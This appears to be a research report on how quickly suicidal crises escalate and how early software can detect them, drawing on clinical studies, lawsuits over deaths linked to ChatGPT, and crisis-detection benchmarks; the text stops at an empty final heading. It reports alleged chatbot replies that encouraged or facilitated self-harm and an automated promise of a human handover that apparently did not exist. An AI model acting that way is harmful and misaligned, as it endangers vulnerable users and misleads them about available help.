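### Feeling trapped, from one hour to the next

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by measuring a possible warning sign first and then checking whether suicidal thoughts increase. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* (Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) did this with entrapment, the feeling of being stuck with no way out, which some theories treat as the main driver of suicidal thoughts. It distinguished internal entrapment, feeling unable to escape one's own thoughts and emotions, from external entrapment,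 feeling unable to escape one's circumstances.

One study followed 91 people who were starting outpatient psychotherapy in Germany. For seven days, participants received ten surveys a day, 30 to 120 minutes apart, and completed 85% of them, a far higher proportion than in Coppersmith's study. When someone felt more trapped in their own mind than usual, their suicidal thoughts tended to be stronger at the next survey. Feeling trapped by their circumstances did not predict stronger suicidal thoughts at the next survey, but it did predict slightly stronger thoughts one or two surveys after that.

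If this is right, "I can't get out of my own head" is a more urgent warning than "I can't get out of this job". But the effects were very small. One extra point of internal entrapment, on a scale of 1 to 5, went with a rise of 0.13 points in suicidal thoughts, on a scale of 4 to 20. The results for external entrapment only just reached statistical significance. Wichelhaus and colleagues describe the internal effect as happening within minutes, but the surveys were at least half an hour apart.

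The study also excluded anyone in an acute suicidal crisis, and the average score for suicidal thoughts was 4.95, barely above the minimum. It covers everyday ups and downs among people in treatment, and nobody yet knows whether entrapment works the same way when a person is close to an attempt.

### Do people climb to a crisis or jump?

In Bryan and colleagues' study of US military clinic patients, 30 of the 52 who reported suicidal behaviour said their suicidal thoughts or plans had begun on the same day as the behaviour or later. Because the researchers recorded only dates, "the same day" could mean ten minutes or ten hours. They call this pattern rapid intensification and conclude that asking every patient about suicide even once a month would probably not detect most such cases. Regular checks would catch most people before an attempt if everyone moved one at a time through the stages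 that many theories describe, from a wish to die to an attempt.

One explanation is that people whose crisis seems to escalate suddenly are returning to a plan they made in an earlier crisis and then shelved, much as one of the Dutch survivors described. Bryan and colleagues reasoned that, if so, these people should report more past suicidal thoughts and behaviour than people whose crisis built up over days. But 70% of the rapid group had such a history, compared with 77% of the slower group. Seven of the 30 said they had never had suicidal thoughts before.

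With 30 people in one group and 22 in the other, this test could easily have missed a real difference. Since people in 70% of the fast cases had a history, shelved plans could still explain many of those cases. But the study suggests that shelved plans can't explain all of them, unless the seven people had forgotten or chose not to say.

Wichelhaus and colleagues name three theories that predict sudden escalation. Fluid vulnerability theory holds that each person has a long-term level of vulnerability, and that circumstances trigger acute crises on top of it. Bryan and colleagues' model builds on this theory by adding the mathematical idea of a cusp, where in some conditions only low risk and high risk are stable and the states in between are improbable. A person near the threshold can take on a little more stress with no visible effect, then shift suddenly to high risk after a little more,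 as a light switch flips under slowly increasing pressure.

In the model, people can reach a suicide attempt by three routes. Some progress gradually, so a referral to therapy may come in time. Some have suicidal thoughts but skip the planning stage, so help has to be ready at short notice. Others go straight from no suicidal thoughts to an attempt. For them, early detection may be impossible, and only protection that is already in place can work.

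Frequent surveys would cast doubt on the cusp model if they showed that most people spend hours at each intermediate level before an attempt. In Coppersmith's data, moderate intent lasted about one hour, less than either low intent (3.9 hours) or severe intent (2.9 hours). This seems to support the model, but middle levels would tend to look short even without a cusp, because people can leave them by moving up or down and can leave the top level only by moving down.

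The suicide crisis syndrome is a proposed clinical state of rigid thinking, frantic hopelessness and emotional pain, which may come only hours or minutes before an attempt. If it is a distinct state, it should be common just before attempts and much rarer on other days for the same people. In the study of hospital patients, Bagge and colleagues found that hopelessness rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5 and inner turmoil from 3.4 to 4.3. These increases are consistent with the syndrome, but both symptoms were already high, and the researchers did not test whether the symptoms occur together as a syndrome.

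In Teismann and colleagues' ambivalence model, a crisis turns when the balance between the wish to die and the wish to live shifts. In Bagge's study, people's sense of having no reason to live grew stronger before their attempts, as the model would predict. Evidence that the wish to live stayed steady until the attempt, or disappeared long before it, would weaken the model. A proper test needs separate ratings of both wishes at short intervals, but Coppersmith's participants rated only their desire and intent to die.

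It is hard to refute any of these theories with a single case history. The cusp model, for example, allows for both gradual and sudden crises, so it can fit almost any individual account after the event. It would be far more useful if it could predict whose crisis is likely to escalate suddenly, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

### High intent is not a forecast

Researchers have very rarely recorded a suicide attempt during monitoring. *Real-time digital monitoring of a suicide attempt by a hospital patient* (Coppersmith, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the only medically documented attempt in a study of 83 psychiatric inpatients. The patient, a woman in her fifties, answered up to six surveys a day about her desire to die, her intent and her ability to resist the urge. In the two days before the attempt, she gave the most severe possible answers to all three questions on four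 surveys. Only 1.3% of all surveys in the study had answers that severe. A wrist sensor also recorded increasing movement and signs of bodily arousal in the days before the attempt.

Her crisis doesn't fit the pattern of intent that fades within three hours. Her intent may have dipped between surveys, but the surveys recorded no dip. She later told staff that she had acted on impulse, which doesn't match the survey record. A researcher who had only interviewed her might have classed this as a sudden attempt. Coppersmith, Wang and colleagues suggest that suicidal thoughts that stay high throughout a day may signal imminent danger more than thoughts that swing up and down. One survivor's attempt can't establish that, and a hospital ward is very different from home.

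Coppersmith's larger study of 105 adults did not measure suicidal behaviour. Nearly a third of the participants rated their intent at 8 or more at least once, but the results don't show how many went on to make an attempt, or whether those who did had longer periods of high intent than the rest. The one to three hours that a period of high intent lasts therefore can't be taken as the time left before an attempt. Most such periods may end without an attempt, and an attempt may come ten minutes into one of them.

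The participants were also volunteers, who completed 39% of the surveys on average. One person completed only 1%. People may stop responding when they feel worst, in which case the surveys would miss the most dangerous hours, or they may stop because they feel better. The two main models included only participants who answered often enough and whose ratings varied. Coppersmith told the Harvard Gazette in *tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) that researchers needed to learn more before offering concrete prescriptions.

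A newer Harvard project follows people at higher risk. According to the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, researchers recruited adults after emergency-room psychiatric care, and 12- to 19-year-olds after inpatient treatment for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Nearly 500 people completed at least one full survey. An app offered them six surveys a day for three months after they went home, then one a day for the next three months. Studies on this scale are more likely to record what happens before an attempt, though several hours can still pass between answers.

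Even a reassuring answer can soon be out of date. In the closely spaced surveys from Coppersmith and colleagues, a person with moderate suicidal desire had a 29% chance of being at the severe level an hour later. The estimate from the widely spaced surveys was 9%. Someone who tells a chatbot at midnight that the thoughts are bad but manageable may be right at the time, but a system that asks only once will not detect it if they get worse by one o'clock.

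## How fast have crises escalated in recorded chatbot conversations?

In the few cases where dated chatbot conversations are public, suicidal crises built up over weeks or months, and one person's final conversation lasted more than four and a half hours. Most of these records come from lawsuits over deaths, so they can't show how often crises develop slowly, develop within minutes, or pass.

### How many people write to ChatGPT about suicide

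According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week having such conversations.

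OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The estimate for users is narrower because it excludes people who only hint at suicide or have suicidal thoughts without a plan or intent. Neither figure measures attempts. Someone who writes about a plan in three different weeks counts once in each week, so the weekly numbers don't add up to a yearly total of users.

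Both estimates depend on software that makes mistakes, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Even a low error rate matters when cases are this rare. If 10 in every 10,000 users write about a plan, software that finds nine of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would report about 19 users, about 10 of them wrongly. The software could also miss people who use indirect language. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially and later measurements might not be comparable.

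Estimates of how many chatbot conversations involve mental health vary widely with the definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The share was 0.21% when only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem were counted, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when every conversation that touched on mental health was included. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship, a category even further from crisis. None of these figures can be used to confirm or correct the 0.15%.

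A weekly percentage also contains no information about speed. For that, the only detailed public evidence is a handful of individual cases.

### Adam Raine: four months of messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* gives a dated account of his conversations with ChatGPT. The account that follows is the family's allegation, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

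Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. In December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By 10 March 2025 he was describing frequent thoughts of suicide and preparations he had not gone through with. He reported a first attempt in the early hours of 22 March and two more on 24 and 27 March. The family counts an episode of self-injury on 4 April as a fourth. He died a week later, about four months after his first dated mention of suicide and 20 days after the first attempt he reported.

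The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags reportedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The same counts appeared in the original lawsuit, which *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarised the day the family filed it.

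If nearly all the flags date from December onwards, and December had only two or three a week, the weeks from January must have averaged about 25, and some must have been well above that. Without the count for each week, a reader can't tell whether the flags climbed steadily or jumped. A reviewer would have had about two months to act after a jump in February, but only days after one in April.

Raine was also writing far more by then, going from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. If a "chat" means a message, flagged messages and total messages grew at roughly similar rates, and in April the software was still flagging only about 1% of messages. A warning system would have detected a steep rise in the number of flagged messages, but might have detected little change in their share of the total.

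The system had flagged his conversations for months, but the family alleges that it gave the last photograph he sent, in the early hours of 11 April, a self-harm score of 0%. OpenAI has said, in a general statement about its safeguards, that when they fail to block content they should have blocked, it is usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

In Raine's last conversation, as his family quotes it, ChatGPT referred to a date in August that he had previously given for his suicide. He died nearly four months before that date. A distant date would have given a reviewer little reason to wait, especially after several recent attempts.

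Some of the timing in the lawsuit is uncertain. The family quotes one message in which Raine said he would die that night and another in which he said a few hours had passed and he still wanted to. If he sent both on the same night, his intent stayed high for several hours, but the messages are undated. The *First Amended Complaint* also gives two dates for what appears to be the same exchange about his parents: five days before his death and 10 April, the day before it.

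### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. It added that in his last weeks he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else.

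OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint used selected portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only a portion of them sealed.

The two sides' numbers can both be right. A hundred referrals over 19 weeks would be about five a week, and software could have flagged hundreds of messages in the same period. Whether the referrals were timely depends on how close they came to the attempts and whether Raine was still willing to use them, and a total doesn't show either.

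The family's account also gives some support to OpenAI's point about his earlier history, because in it he tells ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. If so, the chat log covers only the last part of a much longer history, as it would have for most of the Dutch survivors whom Heesen and colleagues interviewed. The log can show how the crisis developed in the spring of 2025, but not how quickly it progressed from his first suicidal thought.

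### Zane Shamblin: eight weeks, then one long night

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide on 25 July 2025. His parents' *Amended Complaint* against OpenAI and a CNN investigation by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, both describe the timing of his conversations with ChatGPT. CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of messages from his last hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages.

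On 2 June, 53 days before his death, Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours, and his parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only twice.

His parents did not know about these messages, but they noticed that he had stopped answering calls and that his phone had not moved for days. On 17 June they asked the police to check on him. Officers found him at home, and he phoned his parents while the officers were there. There is no sign that his parents or the police learned what he had been telling ChatGPT. He died 38 days after the check.

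His last conversation ran from about 11:35 pm on 24 July to 4:11 am. He told ChatGPT, apparently early in the conversation, that he planned to die that night, though neither account gives the exact time of that message. At about 2 am he was asking himself why he was stalling. Shortly before 4 am, according to Kuznia and colleagues, he expressed regret that he would miss his brother's graduation. Seven minutes later he sent the first of several messages suggesting that he was about to act, and he sent the last 17 minutes after the first.

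ChatGPT first gave him a hotline number that night after about four and a half hours, according to Kuznia and colleagues. That was less than ten minutes before his final message. ChatGPT had also sent an automated message promising that a human would take over, but his parents allege that no such handover existed. The two accounts differ slightly on which of his messages first triggered the automated message. OpenAI told CNN that the case was incredibly heartbreaking and that it was reviewing the lawsuit. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support.

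If these accounts are accurate, the confirm point came hours before Shamblin's death, and most of the intervention window passed before a hotline number appeared. That window was long compared with the ten-minute crises that many survivors describe. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where slow crises unfold.

Shamblin's decision interval can't be determined from the log. He had made preparations before his first message, so he had probably already decided, at least provisionally. But his parents point to the hours that passed and to his conditional wording as evidence that his decision was not final. That fits Teismann and colleagues' view that ambivalence can persist until the attempt. If his intent stayed high throughout, it lasted much longer than the median of about an hour in Coppersmith's surveys. But a person's intent can rise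 and fall while they keep talking about a plan, and nobody was asking Shamblin to rate his.

### Cases reported in 2026

Sophie Rottenberg died in early February 2025, aged 29, and her family chose not to sue. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on a log of nearly 1,800 pages that begins in autumn 2024. She had instructed ChatGPT to act as her therapist, and she told it about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her human therapist, her parents and her best friend. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the 988 crisis line number. NPR doesn't report when she first mentioned suicide or how her last conversation developed, so the case supports a build-up over weeks or months but doesn't show how fast the crisis escalated in the final hours. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's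 responses.

A lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, describes a shorter history. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing his family, announced the case on 16 October. His father says Habib changed his view of life through a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months. The lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

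If that is right, the whole crisis may have developed within those three months, whereas Raine and Shamblin both described earlier suicidal thoughts. But a teenager can hide such thoughts from everyone, and the lawyers' announcement doesn't give the date he first mentioned suicide. In February, OpenAI had asked people to reserve judgment on cases like this because it believes initial filings often omit relevant circumstances. The lawyers expect the case to join a group of lawsuits against the company that a California court is handling together.

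### What researchers have found in real conversations

Lawsuits describe individual cases, but researchers have also begun to study larger collections of real conversations. The most detailed study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and all 19 logs show signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled each message. Two researchers then checked all 81 messages it had labelled as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and confirmed 69 of them.

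That is fewer than one message in 5,000, even in a group selected for psychological harm. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false positives and did not check all the remaining messages for ones the model missed. Still, anyone reading such a log for signs of a crisis would have to find a few sentences among thousands of messages about other things.

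Moore and colleagues looked at what the chatbot wrote soon after each of these messages. It acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, and it discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot, but the published summary of that log contains no times.

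In the study, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. The researchers did not measure whether suicidal messages became more frequent or more explicit over time, and 69 messages from a small group of people would be too few to establish a typical pace.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, to find out how the risk of suicide and self-injury appears in ordinary use and how reliably Ash's safeguards deliver crisis resources. It starts from the premise that people often express this risk in subtle or indirect language, or reveal it gradually. This makes it hard to pinpoint the first sign when timing a crisis. Two careful readers of the same log could choose alert points several messages, or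 several days, apart.

The third study followed a defined group of users, most of whom would never be involved in a lawsuit. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) gave a mental health chatbot called Sona to adults recruited online. In the second phase, all 650 participants had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over 30 days, the system raised 284 alerts about 172 of them (26.5%).

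Only 50 of those alerts came from conversations. The rest came from a standard questionnaire that asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself in the past two weeks. The questionnaire also picks up passing thoughts, so the two kinds of alert are not equivalent. Even so, the software reading people's chats did not flag many of the thoughts they reported on the questionnaire. People may never have mentioned some of these thoughts to the chatbot, and the software may have missed others.

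Glasner and colleagues can't tell how fast risk rose within a conversation, because their software assessed each transcript only after the conversation had ended. An alert therefore shows that a conversation contained a sign of risk, but not whether it came in the second message or the fiftieth. The design is valuable because it includes people who had suicidal thoughts and got through the month. A similar study could measure escalation directly if it recorded the time of each message and any later suicide attempts.

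### Slow build-up and rapid change

In the dated cases, crises built up slowly but also changed rapidly in the same person. According to his family, Raine's messages became more frequent and more explicit over four months. During that period he went through several acute episodes, two to eight days apart. Shamblin disclosed suicidal thoughts over eight weeks, then stated a plan and died in one night.

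The slow part gives other people time to notice that someone is getting worse, if a person or system connects the conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately and reliably when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another. The fast part needs a response the same night, because a person whom a company identified as being at risk in March may be in danger for only two hours in April.

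None of these cases resembles the fastest crises in the clinical research, or the invented conversation with Joanne, but this doesn't mean such crises are rare among chatbot users. Someone who acts within ten minutes of the first thought may write two messages about it, or none. The log would then look like an ordinary conversation that stopped, and the family would have little reason to connect it with the death.

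The records therefore can't show how common either pattern is. Many of the crises described in the Innsbruck interviews lasted only minutes, and few of the patients had told anyone that they wished to die. This suggests that weeks of written warning are less common than the lawsuits alone would imply.

### Which conversations become public

A conversation becomes public only if someone finds it. Raine's parents found his messages when they searched his devices after he died. Shamblin's parents looked at his ChatGPT account two months after his death, at his roommate's suggestion. Rottenberg's log was found months later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop. If a person deletes their chats, or nobody can unlock the phone, the family may never know a record existed.

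Lawyers and journalists then narrow the set of cases further. A lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a death is easier to bring when there are months of messages and many troubling replies, which favours slow crises and long conversations. News coverage concentrates on the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. Of the 61 articles with enough information to classify, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. These figures count articles, not cases, and several articles can describe the same person. Chat logs or screenshots were the source of evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and police or medical documents in only one.

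The largest missing group is people who wrote about suicide but did not attempt it. They probably make up most of the roughly 1.35 million users a week in OpenAI's estimate, since most people with suicidal thoughts never act on them. Some may have calmed down during the conversation, called a helpline or woken a relative. Without their logs, nobody can tell whether features of the fatal cases, such as a rising number of flags or a conversation that runs past 2 am, are warning signs or are just common among distressed people who use chatbots at night. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases that did not end in reported harm.

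The records with known dates are also getting old. Raine, Shamblin and Rottenberg all died between February and July 2025, and 81% of the chats in Moore's study were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI introduced its alerts to parents and trusted contacts only after these deaths. People may still move from suicidal thoughts to action at the same speed, but the chatbot's replies in these logs are a poor guide to how it would reply today.

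Timing alone also can't show that a chatbot made a crisis worse. Raine's use of ChatGPT and his messages about suicide increased together. His parents argue that ChatGPT drew him in and deepened his despair. He may instead have written to it more because he was getting worse, or the same troubles may have increased both his use and his despair. All three explanations predict a rising number of messages followed by an attempt.

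A harmful reply can still worsen a crisis that began years before, so an earlier history of suicidal thoughts doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour either. Rottenberg's mother believes her daughter would have confided in other people if she hadn't had ChatGPT. She may be right, but the log can't show what would have happened without it. To test this, researchers would need to compare people in similar crises who did and did not use a chatbot, or who received different kinds of reply.

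## How early can software recognise a crisis in a conversation?

Software can check a message for signs of a crisis in about a second. It recognises explicit statements of suicidal thoughts fairly well, but often misses the ambiguous hints that come before them. In a 2026 test built to measure this, the best model found 63% of the points at which clinicians saw a crisis emerge or become explicit. About half of the points the model marked did not match the clinicians' points.

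### From messages to minutes

The detection delay has two parts. Computing time is how long the software takes to process one message. Recognition delay is the number of messages between the alert point and the first message the software flags.

Computing time hardly delays recognition. In one test on 200 segments of real conversations from a deployed mental health chatbot, a large language model took less than a second on average to assess each turn. Small models can also detect crises. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a detector that runs entirely on a local machine and found 92% of the crises in its test, a measure known as recall.

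Recognition delay can cost a minute or several days, depending on how often the person writes.

| How often the person writes | Delay of two messages | Delay of five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |
| Every 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Once a day | 2 days | 5 days |

The family's allegations about April 2025 imply that Adam Raine wrote to ChatGPT about once every three waking minutes. Joanne, the invented user, writes less often. If software flagged her conversation two messages after the alert point at 11:52, the flag would come at 12:25, when she has already decided to attempt suicide. If someone hints at suicide, writes one more message and stops, software with a two-message delay would never flag the conversation.

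Developers can shorten the recognition delay by making the software more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. In the test on 200 segments, five clinicians judged which segments showed a risk of suicide or another crisis. The researchers then gave one model five sets of instructions, each more sensitive than the last. The model missed 87% of the risky segments with the least sensitive instructions, and caught 98.9% and 100% with the two most sensitive sets. Its errors were concentrated in segments on which the clinicians disagreed with each other. Because the clinicians labelled whole segments, the results show whether the model recognised a risk, but not how many messages it needed to do so.

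### Finding the exact message

Most tests of chatbots and suicide risk use a single scripted message, according to the 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, so they can't measure how late in a conversation a chatbot recognises a crisis. Byun, Lott and colleagues built CRADLE-Dialogue to test whether models can locate the moment a crisis appears (*Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, 2026). It contains 600 conversations with a total of 8,975 turns (messages from either side). Four mental health professionals labelled each turn for suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, and recorded whether each crisis was current or past.

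The terms alert point (the first ambiguous sign) and confirm point (the first explicit one) come from this test. Alerts aren't labelled with a crisis type because the clinicians would often have to guess it at that stage. General distress, such as exhaustion or frustration, doesn't count as an alert. Each crisis has at most one alert point and one confirm point.

The test treats ideation as active only if the person mentions a method, intent or preparation, which is narrower than the usual clinical definition. So Joanne's message at 12:10, that she has been thinking about killing herself, would be a confirm for passive ideation. Her decision at 12:25 would count as a new crisis with its own confirm.

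A model labelled each user message in order. It worked only from the conversation up to that point and the labels it had already assigned, as a live monitoring system would.

Byun and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the clinicians' labels that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's own labels that were right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

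F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that flags every message has perfect recall, but its low precision pulls the score down. The table below uses micro F1, which pools all the labels before calculating, so common types of crisis count for more than rare ones. The exact-turn score requires the right label on the right message. The whole-conversation score and the last column ignore where the label falls, and the last column also leaves out the alerts.

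| Model | Exact turn | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, explicit disclosures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.9% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 68.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 51.3% | 68.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9% | 67.0% | 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.2% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without that training | 43.8% | 63.4% | 70.6% |

Every model was much better at recognising that a conversation contained a crisis than at finding the message where it appeared. Claude's recall for the exact message was 63.3%, which, together with its F1 score, implies a precision of about 52%.

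The same paper reports that Claude labelled 88.6% of the messages exactly as the clinicians did. Agreement was high largely because most messages contain no sign of a crisis. With 713 labels spread over 4,527 user messages, a program that never flagged anything would have matched the clinicians on at least 84% of them.

Scores were also higher when the person wrote more openly. Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had F1 scores of 72% to 75% for current, active suicidal ideation and 37% to 49% for current alerts. *InvisibleBench* (2025), an older and much smaller test, found a similar pattern. It gave four models 17 scenarios about people caring for a relative, and the models detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis signals and 14% of indirect ones.

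### What the models got wrong

Most of the errors on alerts were misses. Of the 237 alerts the clinicians marked, gpt-oss-120b missed 127 and Gemini missed 99. Recognising some of the missed alerts required an inference. For example, the clinicians took one user's announcement of being "100 days clean" as a sign of a past crisis, but none of the models flagged it.

Models also named a specific crisis too soon. When one user mentioned bandages, several models labelled the message as self-harm before the user had explained the injuries. The clinicians had marked the message only as an alert. The test counts this as an error, but a monitoring system that made the same error would still have raised the alarm at the right moment.

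Mistakes about timing could do more harm in practice. One user described an abusive former partner in the past tense, and every model labelled the abuse as past, although the clinicians judged that the danger was continuing. Software that made the same mistake about suicidal thoughts might treat a current emergency as past.

A few models flagged far too many messages. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, flagged 24.5% of the messages in which the clinicians saw no new sign of a crisis. It found more of the clinicians' labels than Claude did, but its exact-turn F1 was only 33%.

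Byun and colleagues conclude that current models aren't reliable enough for real-time crisis intervention, but the exact-turn score is stricter than that purpose requires. A flag one message late counts as two errors, a missed label and a false one, and so does a flag ten messages late, so the score can't show how long a person would have waited.

Clinicians also struggle to agree on the exact message. In the first round of labelling, the pairs of clinicians agreed completely on 323 of the 600 conversations. F1 scores between two clinicians' current alerts ranged from 32% to 59%, depending on the pair and the round. Claude's 49% falls within that range, though the comparison is rough because the models were scored against the final labels, after the clinicians had settled their disagreements. Still, it suggests that some of the models' apparent failure comes from the ambiguity of early hints,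 which better software would not remove.

### What a written test can't show about real conversations

GPT-5 generated each conversation in CRADLE-Dialogue from a Reddit post that clinicians had already labelled for an earlier test, *CRADLE Bench* (2025). The person who wrote the post had told the whole story at once, and GPT-5 spread it over about 15 turns. Byun and colleagues chose at random whether the crisis would emerge in the first three turns, the next three or later. CRADLE-Dialogue is a fair test of whether software can follow a gradual disclosure, but it doesn't show how gradually real people disclose.

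This also limits what can be learned from the missing alerts. In 214 of the 417 conversations with an explicit disclosure, the clinicians found no earlier hint. If real conversations were similar, even perfect software could give no early warning in about half of the cases. But that proportion partly reflects how GPT-5 wrote the conversations.

Real conversations can be much longer. In *Empath* (2026), a sample of 100 conversations about grief on Crisis Text Line, a US text service with volunteer counsellors, averaged 56.3 turns. The seven settings in CRADLE-Dialogue include therapy sessions, talks with a friend and posts in online forums, but none is a conversation with a chatbot.

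The same caution applies to the success of the specially trained Qwen model. It scored highest on explicit disclosures and nearly matched much larger commercial models on whole conversations. But its training conversations were also GPT-5's versions of Reddit posts, so it may have learned habits of GPT-5's writing that real people don't share.

The scores are also dated, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better. The paper's tables name Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, but an appendix names older versions of both, so it isn't certain which versions the researchers tested.

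### How many turns late?

Areias, Botelho and colleagues measured the delay directly in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026). Most of them work for Sword Health, which developed the detector they tested. A small classifier reads each new message together with the conversation so far. If it flags the message, a second, slower model reasons about whether the danger is real, to filter out figures of speech, exaggeration and accounts of past events. Most messages aren't flagged, so they pass through quickly.

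The researchers generated 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. Five psychologists marked the turns that showed a risk of self-harm or of harm to others, and a turn counted as risky if any one of them marked it. The detector recognised 92% of the conversations that contained a risk and raised no alarm in 85% of the safe ones. Its performance did not decline significantly in longer conversations, although "longer" meant only 19 turns or more.

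On average, the detector's first flag was 1.90 turns away from the psychologists' first mark, and the median difference was zero. A typical flag came on or close to the turn the psychologists chose, but some came much further away. The psychologists also disagreed with each other about timing, by an average of 1.97 turns when they differed, though their median difference was also zero.

If those results hold for real users, the recognition delay would usually be short and matter only for people who write slowly or stop writing early. But the simulated patients came from the same collection of Reddit posts as CRADLE-Dialogue, and a language model wrote their messages. The average also can't include conversations the detector missed altogether.

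### Scores that penalise lateness

F1 does not account for how early an alert comes, so researchers who study social media have developed measures that do. In their tests, software reads a person's posts one at a time and must decide when it has seen enough to raise an alarm.

One measure is the early risk detection error, or ERDE. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the formula, which assigns a cost to each person in the test:

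- No alarm for a person at risk: 1
- An alarm for a person not at risk: 0.129
- No alarm for a person not at risk: 0
- A correct alarm after k messages: 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

The letter o stands for a deadline that the researchers choose. The penalty for a false alarm, 0.129, was the proportion of people with depression in that test. A program's final score is its average penalty across everyone, so lower is better.

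If the deadline is message 5, a correct alarm at message 3 carries a penalty of 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.12. The penalty rises to 0.50 at message 5 and about 0.95 at message 8, almost as much as for missing the person entirely. These penalties depend heavily on the deadline the researchers choose. Moving it to message 10 reduces the penalty for an alarm at message 8 to about 0.12.

Latency-weighted F1 keeps the ordinary F1 score and reduces it according to how late the correct alarms came. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) explains that the delay is based on the median number of messages the system saw before it decided. In the usual formula, k is the number of messages before a correct alarm, and p sets how quickly the penalty grows:

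Penalty = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p(k − 1))) − 1

Latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

An alarm on the first message has no penalty. For a system with an F1 of 0.70 and a median alarm at message 8, the final score is 0.46 if p is 0.1, but 0.68 if p is 0.01. Two research teams could therefore describe the same system as slow or almost instant, depending on the p they choose. Because the score uses the median, it includes no penalty for delay if just over half of the correct alarms come on the first message, however late the others are.

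Neither measure suits chatbots without changes, because both count from the person's first message. Someone might ask for homework help for 40 messages and first hint at suicide in the 41st. Software that flagged that message immediately could not have acted sooner, but it would get nearly the maximum penalty under ERDE with a deadline of 5. A better measure would start counting at the alert point and would count minutes as well as messages, because two messages can be sent one minute apart or two days apart.

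### Detectors in use

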